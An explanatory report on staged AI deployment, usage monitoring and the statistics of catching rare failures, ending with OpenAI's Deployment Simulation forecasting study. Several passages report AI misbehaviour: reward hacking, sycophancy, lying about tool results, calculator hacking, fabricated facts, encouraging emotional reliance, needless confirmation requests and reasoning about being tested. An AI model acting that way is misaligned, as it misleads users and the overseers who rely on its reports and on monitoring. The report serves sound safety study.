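# Staged Deployment and Post-Deployment Monitoring as Feedback on AI Training Decisions

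## What the practices are and where the delay comes from

In staged deployment, a developer releases a new AI model to successively larger or less trusted groups of users and decides between stages whether to continue. In post-deployment monitoring, the developer reviews conversations, counts failures and collects reports of problems to learn how the model behaves in use. Developers adopted both practices mainly to limit harm, but both also give them feedback on training. A developer who chooses a dataset is predicting how the finished model will treat people, and often nobody can check that prediction until people use the model.

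The delay between releasing a model and correcting a problem can be days or a whole model generation. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users found it excessively flattering. An earlier problem took longer to correct. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company first thought of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as an internal research artifact and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It corrected this mistake by filtering more for later models.

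Both cases began with a training decision, which is any choice that shapes a model's behaviour during training, such as a reward signal, a dataset or even a bug left in the pipeline. The feedback delay is the time from that decision until the developer has learned its effect, traced the effect to its cause and corrected it.

### How a model is trained and updated

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm processes an enormous amount of text and code and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) remarks on how broad the resulting abilities are for such a simple objective. Pre-training is slow and expensive, so developers do it rarely, and everything that follows builds on the data they chose.

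Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common methods in its report on frontier mitigations. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of example answers to imitate, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer turns their preferences into a score called a reward signal, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Some developers have another AI judge the answers using written principles. For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, the reward can come from the task itself, such as whether the code is safe.

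A training score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to raise its score in ways the developer doesn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking. The Forum's examples are answers that run long because length scores well, and answers that appeal to the evaluators' biases. Reward hacking is hard to detect during training because the score goes up.

After release, a developer can repeat post-training with new data or a revised reward and release the updated model under the same product name. A product that the public thinks of as one model may therefore be a series of versions, each with its own training decisions. A successor model may also reuse data, reward signals, code or weights from its predecessor, which can carry over old mistakes.

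Developers test systems before release and catch many problems, but they cannot work out the rest from theory. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and that the results get harder to interpret as the systems get more capable.

### Five parts of the delay

Suppose a reward signal has unintentionally trained a model to reassure users about symptoms that a doctor should check. Five things have to happen before the developer has dealt with the problem.

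*Exposure* comes first: the model has to reach people who ask about symptoms. If only the company's programmers use it, the fault can remain for months without consequence. The next stage is *occurrence*, when someone describes the right sort of symptom in the right way to trigger the failure. *Detection* follows when a person or a program notices that the answer was bad. The user who received it may be unlikely to notice, because it told them not to worry. *Attribution* means tracing the behaviour to the reward signal and ruling out other possible causes, such as the fine-tuning data or an unrelated change in the same update. *Correction* of the fault is the final stage.

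A rollback, which replaces the deployed version with an earlier one, may take only hours, but it leaves the faulty reward signal in the training pipeline, where it can affect the next run. Fixing the signal takes longer because the developer has to train and test the model again. If the developer has published the weights, neither fix changes the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What each practice shortens

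Staged deployment shortens the wait before a model reaches users, because a developer can give it to a few people well before it would be willing to release it to everyone. The earliest stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Small stages also help with correction. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that while only a few selected customers have a hosted model, the provider can update or withdraw it with little disruption. This works as long as the provider keeps control of the weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

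In canary deployment, a practice from software engineering, the developer sends a small share of live traffic, perhaps one per cent, to the new version and compares it with the old one before sending more. The new version is exposed to normal use sooner than in a staged release because its first users are drawn from the general public, whereas an early stage usually has hand-picked users. The developer can also correct problems quickly because the old version is still running.

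An A/B test assigns live users at random to one of two versions and compares the versions on chosen metrics. It is the only practice here that helps much with attribution, because if the groups differ by more than chance allows, the difference between the versions caused it. However, when the new version bundles ten training changes, the test cannot separate their effects, and it gives no information about behaviour that the chosen metrics do not measure.

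Usage monitoring is the automated or human review of production traffic (the real conversations and agent sessions a deployed model handles), and it shortens the time needed to detect a behaviour. The reviewer is usually a grader, a model or classifier that labels each transcript as showing a given behaviour or not. The Frontier Model Forum describes a range of tools, from probes that read a model's internal activations and take little compute, through trained classifiers and prompted language models, to human reviewers, who are slow but handle ambiguous cases better. Unlike live monitoring, stored logs let a developer who knows what to look for search old traffic and find out when the behaviour began, which is a first step toward attribution. Users may reasonably object to the company keeping those logs.

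An incident report is a record of a failure or near-failure that someone shares with the public, a regulator, a database or other developers. These reports help developers detect problems sooner, especially when the harm happens after the conversation ends and so isn't in the transcript. If a second developer is using a similar reward signal and reads the report in time, it can learn of the problem without waiting for it to appear in its own model.

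These practices pull against each other, and some invented numbers show how. Say a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the developer needs ten cases before it notices a pattern, and it then needs three days to put things right. In a trial with 5,000 conversations a day, ten cases take on average 200 days to build up, and the three days of repair add almost no further harm. On a product with 100 million conversations a day, the ten cases arrive in about a quarter of an hour, and the three days of repair cost another 3,000 failures. (Averages flatter the small trial, which may well end before it has seen a single case.)

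The smaller the stage, the less harm failures do and the longer they take to occur. How wide a stage should be depends on how bad one failure is and how fast the developer can detect, trace and fix it. A company with good monitoring and a working rollback can therefore use wider stages than one without. Careful, vetted users make an early stage safer because they are unlike the public, but this also makes them less likely to trigger the failures that the public will.

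### From GPT-2 to "iterative deployment"

The best-known early case of staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2. Between February and November 2019, the company published the model in four sizes, smallest first, and used the time between releases to study how risks and benefits changed with size, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains. The company was worried about misuse, chiefly people generating deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Each stage made a larger model available to everyone, whereas developers now usually release the same model to more people at each stage.

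When OpenAI released the largest version, it described what it had learned over nine months of staged release. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the small gap made OpenAI more inclined to release the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It could have missed misuse because anyone could run the published weights on their own machine, where OpenAI could not monitor them. Most of the exercise concerned what outsiders might do with the model, and little of it gave OpenAI feedback on how it had trained the model.

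OpenAI could see more of how people used its models with GPT-3, because from June 2020 developers reached it through an API, an interface to a model running on OpenAI's own servers. Access was at first limited to a private beta. OpenAI had prepared for political influence operations, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because it thought the danger was long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI also built classifiers to detect content that broke its rules and used them to filter pre-training data, so what it learned in deployment eventually affected a training decision.

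By February 2023 this had become OpenAI's stated approach, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* called the principle iterative deployment and argued that because AI improves in steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company contrasted this with its caution over GPT-2, which it now attributed to an expectation that advanced AI would arrive in one sudden jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a co-author of the 2022 retrospective, objected that GPT-2's gradual release had already been iterative. He seems right about the procedure, since OpenAI released a version, watched what happened, and then decided on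 the next. Whether developers can safely rely on deployment to show them their mistakes is a separate question that is still disputed.

The idea spread beyond the companies into policy proposals. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever a model's use revealed significant new information about it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommended trying frontier models in limited, experimental settings before full deployment, though it described this approach as an emerging and less-explored safeguard.

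### The usual sequence in 2026

Large developers now tend to release a frontier model in three steps: internal use, then selected partners, then general release. The internal step has become a milestone in itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, includes a chart of the company's engineers' output that marks internal access to the model Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Internal use can also reveal failures that evaluations miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused access to a model because limited internal use had exposed such failures.

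The GPT-6 Astra rollout is an example of the later steps. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing the model to select cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A day later, it was extending access to Business and Pro customers, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. A day is long enough to notice an outage or a glaring fault, but hardly long enough for much else. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. Unless the first customers had the model earlier than the announcement suggests, that step probably did more to control who got Astra first than to help OpenAI learn about its training.

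### Why the delay matters more as AI does the research

AI systems now do a large part of the work of building AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from coding agents for every human workday, and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule.

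Even if the delay stays the same, a lab that makes training changes faster will make more of them before it learns what any one of them did. If learning this takes six weeks, a lab making ten changes a week will have made sixty more by then, and a lab making thirty a week will have made 180. If the original change was faulty, some of the later ones will build on it, and all of them will be possible causes the lab has to consider when it tries to attribute the fault. If the next model begins training within the six weeks, it may have the fault as well. Anthropic raises a worse version as one possible future, in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors and people understand it less each time.

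As OpenAI stresses, people still decide what to scale, pause or deploy, but less human attention now goes into each smaller choice. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and one employee there described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The company has added an automated reviewer, and estimates that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service before they reached production, leaving the rest to be found later. These were ordinary software bugs, but a bug in a training pipeline gets past reviewers in much the same way. When people are less able to check a decision by reading it, they have to rely more on its outcomes. Pachocki argues that the ability to test alignment techniques empirically matters more at present than the techniques themselves.

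The same tools can shorten parts of the delay. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. But an engineer has to know about a problem before asking an agent to trace it, and a model that has become slightly too agreeable is harder to notice than crashing jobs.

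## Statistics: how much use it takes to reveal a rare failure

A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in ten million may never do so while only a few people use it, and even careful monitoring can't detect a failure that hasn't happened yet. How long a failure takes to appear depends mainly on the failure rate (the share of uses in which it occurs) and on how much people use the model.

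Call the failure rate p. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, then n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 10 million and the product handles 100 million conversations a day. (These numbers are invented, and most of what follows uses them too.) A canary deployment on 1% of traffic gives the new version a million conversations a day. The chance that the failure has occurred at least once is 9.5% after a day, 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days, by which time the canary has handled 30 million conversations. At full traffic, 30 million conversations take about seven hours.

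Real conversations don't all carry the same risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing the bad behaviour and multiply the chances that each one goes well. If every conversation is a fresh draw from the same population, the simple formula still works, with p as the average. In their tests on Claude models, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. A single refusal for each suspicious prompt is therefore weak evidence of safety. The researchers also developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a larger volume of use.

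### What a clean trial rules out

Most limited rollouts of a decent model will show no cases of a rare failure. To see what that is worth, find the failure rate at which a clean run of n uses would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n independent uses produce no failures, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses would be less than one in 20.

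A developer should multiply the bound by its full traffic before treating it as reassuring. One day of the canary with no observed failures gives a bound of 3 in a million, which is compatible with 300 failures a day after general release, when there are 100 million conversations a day. Thirty such days still allow ten failures a day. That number would hardly matter if the failures were rude replies, but it would if they were working instructions for a weapon.

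The count also restarts whenever the model changes. If the developer ships a new version every two weeks, each version's canary covers at most 14 million conversations, and the best possible bound is about 1 in 4.7 million. Pooling several versions would require assuming that the training changes between them had no effect on the failure, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

### What staging does and does not buy

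The table uses the same failure, at 1 in 10 million, and assumes the developer needs three days to react after noticing a case.

| Stage | Conversations a day | Time to a 95% chance of at least one failure | Average failures during a three-day reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 5,000 | 16 years | 0.0015 |
| Canary on 1% | 1 million | 30 days | 0.3 |
| Canary on 10% | 10 million | 3 days | 3 |
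| Full traffic | 100 million | 7 hours | 30 |

Stage size does not affect the average number of failures up to and including the first one the developer notices. If the developer notices every failure, that number is one. If it notices one in ten, the number is ten, and ten failures take on average 100 days to occur on the 1% canary and one day at full traffic.

The number of failures that occur while the developer reacts does shrink in proportion to the stage's traffic, because it averages the failure rate × daily traffic × the reaction time in days. If one failure in ten is noticed, the canary leads to about 30 fewer failures than full release but requires 99 more days of waiting. That may be too long for a lab that changes its training every week.

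Canaries work very well for common failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a failure appears in the canary about every 14 minutes, so the developer loses almost no time in detecting it. If the developer then takes three days to react, about 300 failures occur in that time, compared with 30,000 at full traffic. Canaries reveal rare failures slowly, and may end too early to catch them at all. A one-week canary has about an even chance of finishing without a single case of the 1-in-10-million failure. The developer then expands the deployment, and the failures that occur during the reaction period happen at full traffic anyway.

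None of this helps much if even one failure is unacceptable. Jones and colleagues make this point about high-stakes misuse, which is why they want to forecast such failures before any occur.

### Comparing two versions

Some training mistakes make an existing failure more common. To detect such a mistake, the developer has to compare failure rates, usually with an A/B test, which takes far more data than observing a single failure.

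The size of the test depends on which errors the developer will tolerate. At 5% significance, it accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between versions that are in fact alike. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size it has chosen. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, both small, the number of conversations needed in each arm of the test is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

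The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. If the new version doubles a failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 conversations per arm. The old version would then produce about 24 failures and the new one about 47, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. The 1% canary collects its 235,000 conversations in under six hours.

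The number of conversations needed rises quickly as failures get rarer or changes get smaller. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10 million takes about 235 million conversations per arm, or nearly eight months of canary traffic. Even splitting all traffic equally between the versions would take five days. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 takes 16 million conversations per arm.

A developer with months of traffic on the old version can treat its failure rate as known, which cuts the first example to about 157,000 conversations, all on the new version. But this gives up the randomisation that made the comparison convincing. If users have started asking for different things since the old data was collected, the developer may blame the new version for a difference caused by the new requests.

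*Repeated looks.* The formula assumes that the developer looks at the results once, at the end. In practice, people watch a dashboard and stop the test when a difference crosses the significance threshold. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, and with twenty looks it is about 25%. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Applying the same stricter threshold at each of five looks raises the maximum sample by about 23%, to roughly 290,000 per arm, although a test of a much worse version will often stop well before that. Schemes that require very strong evidence at the early looks raise the maximum by only about 3%. Testing many metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty unrelated metrics, each tested at 5%, will produce one false alarm on average when nothing has changed.

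*Clustered users.* Conversations also come in clusters, because the same person returns with similar habits and requests. Twenty conversations from one user contain less information than one each from twenty users. If every user has m conversations, and the outcomes of any two conversations from the same user have correlation r, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the required sample from 235,000 to about 459,000.

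Clustering can interfere even more with the search for a first case. Suppose one user in a million has an unusual combination of settings that makes the model fail in every tenth conversation. The average failure rate is again 1 in 10 million. If the product has 50 million users and the canary always serves the same 1% of them, those 500,000 people include on average 0.5 users with these settings. There is a 61% chance that they include none, in which case the canary can run for a year without a failure. The simple formula would have given a 95% chance of a case within 30 days. Moving different users into the canary over time fixes this, but it means the product keeps changing for users.

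### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the developer recognises failures perfectly. At a million conversations a day, it needs an automated grader, which will miss some real failures and flag some harmless conversations. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

Even a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate produces mostly false alerts when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 1 in a million, a million conversations contain one real failure on average, and the grader has a 90% chance of flagging it. It also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If the failure rate is 1 in 10 million, about one alert in 11,000 is real.

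Missed failures matter less than false alarms here, because 90% sensitivity lengthens the 30-day wait only to about 33 days, while someone has to review the false alarms. If a person needs two minutes per alert, the canary's 1,000 alerts a day would occupy about four people full time, and the 100,000 a day from full traffic would occupy more than 400. In practice the developer would pass the alerts to a second, slower grader. If this grader also catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of what it reads, about one in 13 of the remaining alerts is real when the failure rate is 1 in a million, which people can manage. The calculation assumes that the two graders' mistakes are unrelated. Two language models given similar instructions may well misjudge the same transcripts, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms than calculated.

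False alarms also make it harder to compare versions. In the A/B test above, the new version doubled a failure from 1 to 2 in 10,000. With this grader, the share of flagged conversations rises only from about 10.9 to 11.8 in 10,000, so the test needs about 2.2 million conversations per arm, more than nine times as many as before. If the new version instead only wrote in a slightly different style, and this raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, the developer would see almost the same increase in alerts and could easily conclude that a harmless training change had doubled the failure rate. People therefore have to check a sample of alerts from both versions before the developer can trust the difference.

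### Failures whose trigger is missing

All these calculations assume that the failure can happen in the stage the developer is watching, but some failures can't. A model may misuse a tool that nobody has connected yet, go wrong on dates after next January, or lose track of its instructions on tasks longer than any the early users attempt. The failure rate in the stage is then zero, so the chance of seeing the failure, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is also zero, however many more uses of the same kind the developer adds.

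The failure rate is the share of uses that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance of failure when the trigger is present. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 becomes a day-long task and that the model fails in 1% of those. The overall rate is 1 in 10 million, so the developer needs about 30 million ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the early stage caps tasks at an hour, the failure will never appear at that stage. But if the developer suspects that long tasks are the problem, it can test them directly, and 300 day-long tasks are enough for the same 95% chance.

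That reduces the use needed by a factor of 100,000, but only if the developer guesses the trigger. So the variety of use in a deployment stage can matter more than the stage's size. A few hundred customers with unusual tools and very long jobs may reveal failures that a million people asking for recipes never would, although those customers are a poor sample for estimating how often the public will encounter a failure.

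Jones and colleagues also separate the two problems. They attribute some missed failures to the volume of queries and others to a shift in the kind of query between testing and deployment, but their experiments address only volume. They suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test, but concede that this does not handle changes over time and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Developers can fake the date in a test, but they can't include requests that users haven't sent yet.

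### The same arithmetic on the road

Driverless cars offer a check on this reasoning, because their developers count miles and crashes and the failures that matter most are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the zero-failure calculation, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

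That was the easier case, because it assumed no deaths. To show with 95% confidence and 80% power that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate were safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure test for them needs only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving before release. They recommended also using other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and designing regulations to change as evidence came in.

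One objection is that the calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car beforehand. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues, argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. This seems right, and it applies to language models too. Suppose a developer's earlier tests leave it with a 10% suspicion that a model has the 1-in-10-million failure. A clean week of the canary lowers the suspicion to about 5%, and a clean month to about 0.5%. A developer that began at 50% would still be at 33% after the week. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

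Ten years later, by the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND figure. It did so by carrying passengers in several cities, so most of the evidence came after release, as Kalra and Paddock would have expected. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

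Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few to distinguish even a large improvement from luck. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions in most of this research, because splitting them would leave too little data for each. The total is therefore better evidence about the programme as a whole than about the software now in the cars.

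The human benchmarks leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven only limited miles and where the problems appeared. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had opened freeways to driverless rides in five of its 13 operating areas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, another seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began installing corrected software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

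On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The department said earlier corrections had not fixed a pattern of "recurrent incursions". Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 case.

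The 82% figure compares driving on ordinary streets, so these failures don't contradict it. The cars would not meet a closed freeway ramp or a rolling police roadblock there, however many miles they drove. Waymo had known about the construction-zone trigger since April, so it was no longer new by November, but the police manoeuvre was a different trigger.

The failures also came in clusters. The 13 entries in the spring and the three in November fell on only four dates, because cars running the same software met the same roadworks and made the same mistake. The 16 failures are therefore closer to four independent observations of how often the cars go wrong.

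It is just as hard to show that a correction has worked. The evidence depends on how many closures the cars met, however many uneventful miles they drove in the more than four months between the return to freeways and the Route 101 closure. If the old software had entered one closure in 100, the new software would have to pass about 300 without entering any before Waymo could say with 95% confidence that it was better.

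## Experiments: forecasting failures from earlier traffic

A developer that already runs a chatbot has many real user requests on record, and it can test a new model on them before anyone uses it. For failures that ordinary requests trigger, this removes most of the wait for exposure and occurrence, the first two parts of the feedback delay.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calling the method Deployment Simulation. They had three criticisms of the usual pre-release tests. People write tests for the failures they can think of, so the tests miss new kinds of failure. Deliberately difficult prompts show how a model behaves under pressure but give little idea of how often it will misbehave in normal use. And models often recognise a test, which may change how they act.

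### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose the public is using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. It picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message. The paper calls this the prefix. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for uncatalogued kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, writes a grader for each category and freezes the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real GPT-5.4 traffic and compares the flagged share with the forecast.

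Freezing the graders means a later difference can't come from a change in how OpenAI measures, but the forecast still predicts only what the graders will flag. If a grader misses half the real cases both before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate is twice the predicted one.

Replay avoids one problem with comparing a new version against old data, because both models can answer the same requests. It also exposes nobody to the candidate, so a developer could run it on unfinished models, or on two copies that differ in a single training change to help identify that change's effects. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mentions that the company has used the method during development to find blind spots in its other tests.

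The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not include users' reactions to what the new model wrote. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The estimates may still be poor for failures that build up slowly, because the old model wrote every earlier reply in the prefix.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason at length before answering. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine categories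 of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned.

One baseline was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. In the disallowed-content categories that both methods cover, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where none of the models had produced a bad answer. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of at least that size.

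The forecast rates were also reasonably accurate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger than the median.

However, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction in advance. They scored each forecast p against the K failures that the graders found in N real replies, using

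−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many categories had similar rates in the two models, and there "no change" is hard to beat. In the 11 categories that moved by at least 1.5 times, the simulation had the smaller error in eight.

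That last result is of limited use to a developer, who has only the old rates and the forecasts and doesn't know beforehand which categories' rates will change. The table lists the six categories in which the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of about two or more, followed by emotional reliance, where the difference was smaller.

| Category (flags per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
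|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The method did best on lying about tools (first row), which tripled. The forecast came within about 4% of the real rate. It got the direction of change right in four of the six categories. In the other two, it predicted a large improvement, but the behaviour got worse. The rise in emotional reliance, where the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, would have surprised OpenAI whichever method it used.

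The researchers tested direction by comparing a simulated GPT-5.4 with a simulated GPT-5.2. This is safer than comparing a simulation with real traffic, because a bias that both simulations share partly cancels out.

The final GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after release. The team registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, when the model had been public for weeks. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so the forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the launch. After looking, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts against, including a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better. With them corrected, its advantage over Challenging Prompts on the same score is marginal (p = 0.047),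 and the researchers do not call it confirmed. They deserve credit for reporting all of this in the paper.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is fairly harmless, but it is the kind of training mistake a developer would like to catch early, and it was still present two models later.

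It is also the simulation's worst failure. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone, when it had tripled since GPT-5.2.

To find out why forecasts miss, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. If the rate in this simulation differs from GPT-5.4's real rate, the simulated environment must differ from the real one, because the requests are the same. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently on GPT-5.2's prefixes than on its own, the cause is a change in what people asked and in the conversations leading up to it.

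In an invented example, the forecast is 20, the replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic gives 16 and the real rate is 40. The environment makes the simulation too low by a factor of 2.5 (16 against 40), while the shift in prompts makes it too high by a factor of 1.25 (20 against 16). These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of two.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. A new set of forecasts is needed to test whether the fix eliminates the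 21-fold error.

Prompt shift may matter more when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, since people will then use it differently. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) account for some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent traffic would have been better.

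The audit for new failures, run on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release. But the researchers ran this test afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour in their data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the audit would find unknown, rarer failures.

The researchers audited real GPT-5.4 traffic and found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude that no new kind is more frequent than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations.

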